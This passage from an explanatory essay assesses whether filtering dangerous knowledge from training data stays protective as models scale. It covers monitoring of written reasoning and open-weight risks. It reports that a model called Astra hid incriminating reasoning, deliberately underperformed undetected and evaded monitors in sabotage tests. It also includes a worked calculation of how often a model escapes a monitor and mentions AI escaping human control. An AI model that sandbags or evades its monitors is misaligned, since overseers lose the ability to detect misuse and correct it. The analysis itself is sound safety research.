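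Another of Rathi and Radford's findings makes the conjecture more plausible. They showed that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if the developer sets it to delete anything remotely suspicious. This also deletes a lot of harmless text, but they argue that a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. The same ability to learn from fewer examples could help a model learn the forget domain from what the filter missed. Which effect is larger presumably depends on how much of each kind of text survives.

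If a filter's error rate stays constant, the amount of text it misses grows with the training data. Suppose 2% of the text concerns the forget domain and the filter misses 1% of that. A training set of 10 billion tokens would then include 2 million tokens on the subject, and one of 10 trillion would include 2 billion. That is more than six times the 305 million tokens with which O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models. The comparison overstates the danger, since missed text is likely to be fragmentary and an attacker would choose good material.

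Labelling may get harder too. Rathi and Radford labelled medical text using models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data, but it may not need one, because recognising that a passage is about virology is much easier than using the information in it. Spotting text that teaches a dangerous skill without mentioning the subject is harder, and Rathi and Radford's classifiers weren't designed to do that.

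### Longer reasoning and monitoring

Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful even if the trend reverses. A model that lacks the knowledge would have to reason at length to complete a dangerous task, which would give a monitor more written reasoning to examine and make jailbreaks easier to catch.

A simple calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of recognising each dangerous step, independently of the others. A model that recalls the answer in one step escapes detection 95% of the time, while one that needs 40 steps to derive it escapes only 13% of the time. If the reasoning becomes harder to interpret and the chance per step falls to 1%, the model that needs 40 steps escapes 67% of the time.

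A derivation from retained knowledge starts with ordinary chemistry or biology and may not look dangerous until near the end. A monitor sensitive enough to react earlier would also interrupt legitimate scientists. A model may also infer something without writing out any reasoning for a monitor to read, as GPT-3.5 did when it identified Paris from scattered distances. Monitoring works best for long derivations that the model carries out when it answers.

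It also assumes that written reasoning stays informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks.

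Most of these findings are about a model hiding its own misbehaviour, in tests where OpenAI told it to evade monitoring. The findings are still relevant to misuse, because a person misusing a model could give it similar instructions. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed extra reasoning inside ordinary text, and therefore thinks the problem may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Rebuilding removed knowledge would need a lot of reasoning. On present evidence, Rathi and Radford's reply is weaker for Astra than for earlier models, but it hasn't failed.

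However, the technology news site The Stack reports that Astra's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, so the decline isn't limited to short answers. It quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, who is "deeply worried" by the trend and currently sees no good substitute for this kind of monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry less about Astra itself than about the precedent set by its looped Transformer, a design that runs its computation through the same layers repeatedly. They fear that other companies will take the technique further until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps. A monitor could still check such a model's final answer, but a filtered model would then reveal no more to it than an unfiltered one.

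The reply already mostly fails for open-weight models, because anyone who runs a model on their own machines can switch off the monitor, and the developer can't see what the model writes. Some protection might remain for very large models, which many people use through a hosting company that could check for misuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. But a capable group can strip out a model's safeguards and share the result with others. Developers most need removal to work on open-weight models, because so few other safeguards survive release, yet longer reasoning helps developers least with these models.

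### What institutions say about open-weight models

Official and expert bodies generally recommend filtering but don't forecast how long it will work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes training data curation as a state-of-the-art method for making open-weight models safer when people modify them. It cites as an example O'Brien and colleagues' measurement of how well filtering resists retraining. That result still stands, but it comes from models of a single size, and O'Brien now puts less weight on it.

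Casper and 21 co-authors, including O'Brien, are more cautious in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and don't predict whether removal will become less effective. They say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering. They also ask whether models can learn dangerous capabilities from harmless data in practice, and how that changes with scale. They write that an attacker can undo any safeguard with enough retraining on enough data, so developers can only hope to make this burdensome enough.

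Casper and colleagues give one reason to expect knowledge removal to have lasting value even when models have search tools. Human experts find answers on the web more effectively than non-experts, so a model that knows a subject may also search better than one that doesn't. This fits the earlier evidence that much of expertise is recognising what matters. However, Casper and colleagues know of no direct test in large models, and a model that reasons better might learn what to search for as it reads.

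Bengio and colleagues likewise describe current limits. IISD, a policy research institute, summarises their February 2026 report as finding that technical safeguards are improving but have significant limitations, and that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace. According to Tse and colleagues, the report considers tamper-resistant training promising but hard to make robust. It also warns that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each one looks acceptable. A developer who judges a filter only by comparing each new model with the last could miss the cumulative increase.

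Tse and colleagues' framework, from November 2026, is among the most favourable to filtering. They call filtering one of the most durable defences available, because a user can't reactivate a capability that the model never learned. They work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the company behind the open-weight GLM models, so some of them have a commercial interest in open release. They are right about reactivation, but a user could still teach the model the capability or give it the relevant documents. They acknowledge the problem with documents and recommend combining filtering with other defences. They also want developers to repeat safety tests whenever a model's tools or training change materially, which would be sensible if Wei is right about tools.

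Anthropic's published research is more hopeful than Wei's post. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the modular training method discussed earlier, reports that getting around the protection became relatively harder and more expensive as the experimental models grew. It suggests that such methods could offer more robust control over who can use dangerous knowledge. But Anthropic hasn't used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The paper also warns that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, which would limit removal in both weak and strong models.

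### Weaker models, a middle range, or time

None of these people or organisations gives a probability or date for knowledge removal becoming less protective, and nobody else seems to have published a numerical forecast. Their expectations differ partly because they are considering different benefits of removal.

Some forum readers suspect that removal works mainly on weak models. The commenter who raised the original objection in O'Brien's notes thought language models might never be able to reconstruct what a filter removed, but warned that if they could, filtering might fail against models that reason better. Removal would then work mainly on models that couldn't do much harm anyway. Rathi and Radford's conjecture implies that removal has its greatest relative effect in a middle range, before large models start to catch up. The hump-shaped protective gap described earlier also peaks in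 a middle range, but there the reason is that weak models can't use dangerous knowledge even when they have it. The two peaks may occur at different levels of ability.

Others value removal as a way to gain time. O'Brien's remark that aggressive filtering may work for a time is consistent with this view. One reader of his notes proposed the much more drastic step of filtering out everything about programming, to delay the point at which an AI could escape human control. The reader doubted that any company would agree, because coding ability is one of the main reasons to build these systems.

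How many successful attacks removal prevents in total depends on how quickly models pass through the range where it works. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a month, and removal prevents 46 successes in every 100 attempts by models in the middle range, as in the invented example given earlier. If models stay in that range for two years, removal prevents about 1,100 successes. If they pass through it in six months, it prevents about 280. The protective gap is the same in both cases, so someone who expects fast progress can think, without contradiction, that removal works well but will be worth little overall.

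The delay also helps more if defenders use it. Tse and colleagues argue that open release can help defenders too, but it lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than open-weight models improve and attackers obtain them. A few months might be enough time to fix a software flaw but far too little to develop a vaccine.

A checkable forecast would have to specify a test, a kind of model and a date. One example is whether anyone will show by the end of 2028 that a filtered model with at least 100 billion parameters has a recovery share above 50% without documents, tools or retraining. The forum commenter raised this possibility but didn't predict it. Wei and O'Brien could both be right even if no such model ever exceeds 50%, because their reasons mostly concern models that can look things up and attackers who can retrain them. Testing their forecasts would require asking the same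 question about a model with a search tool.
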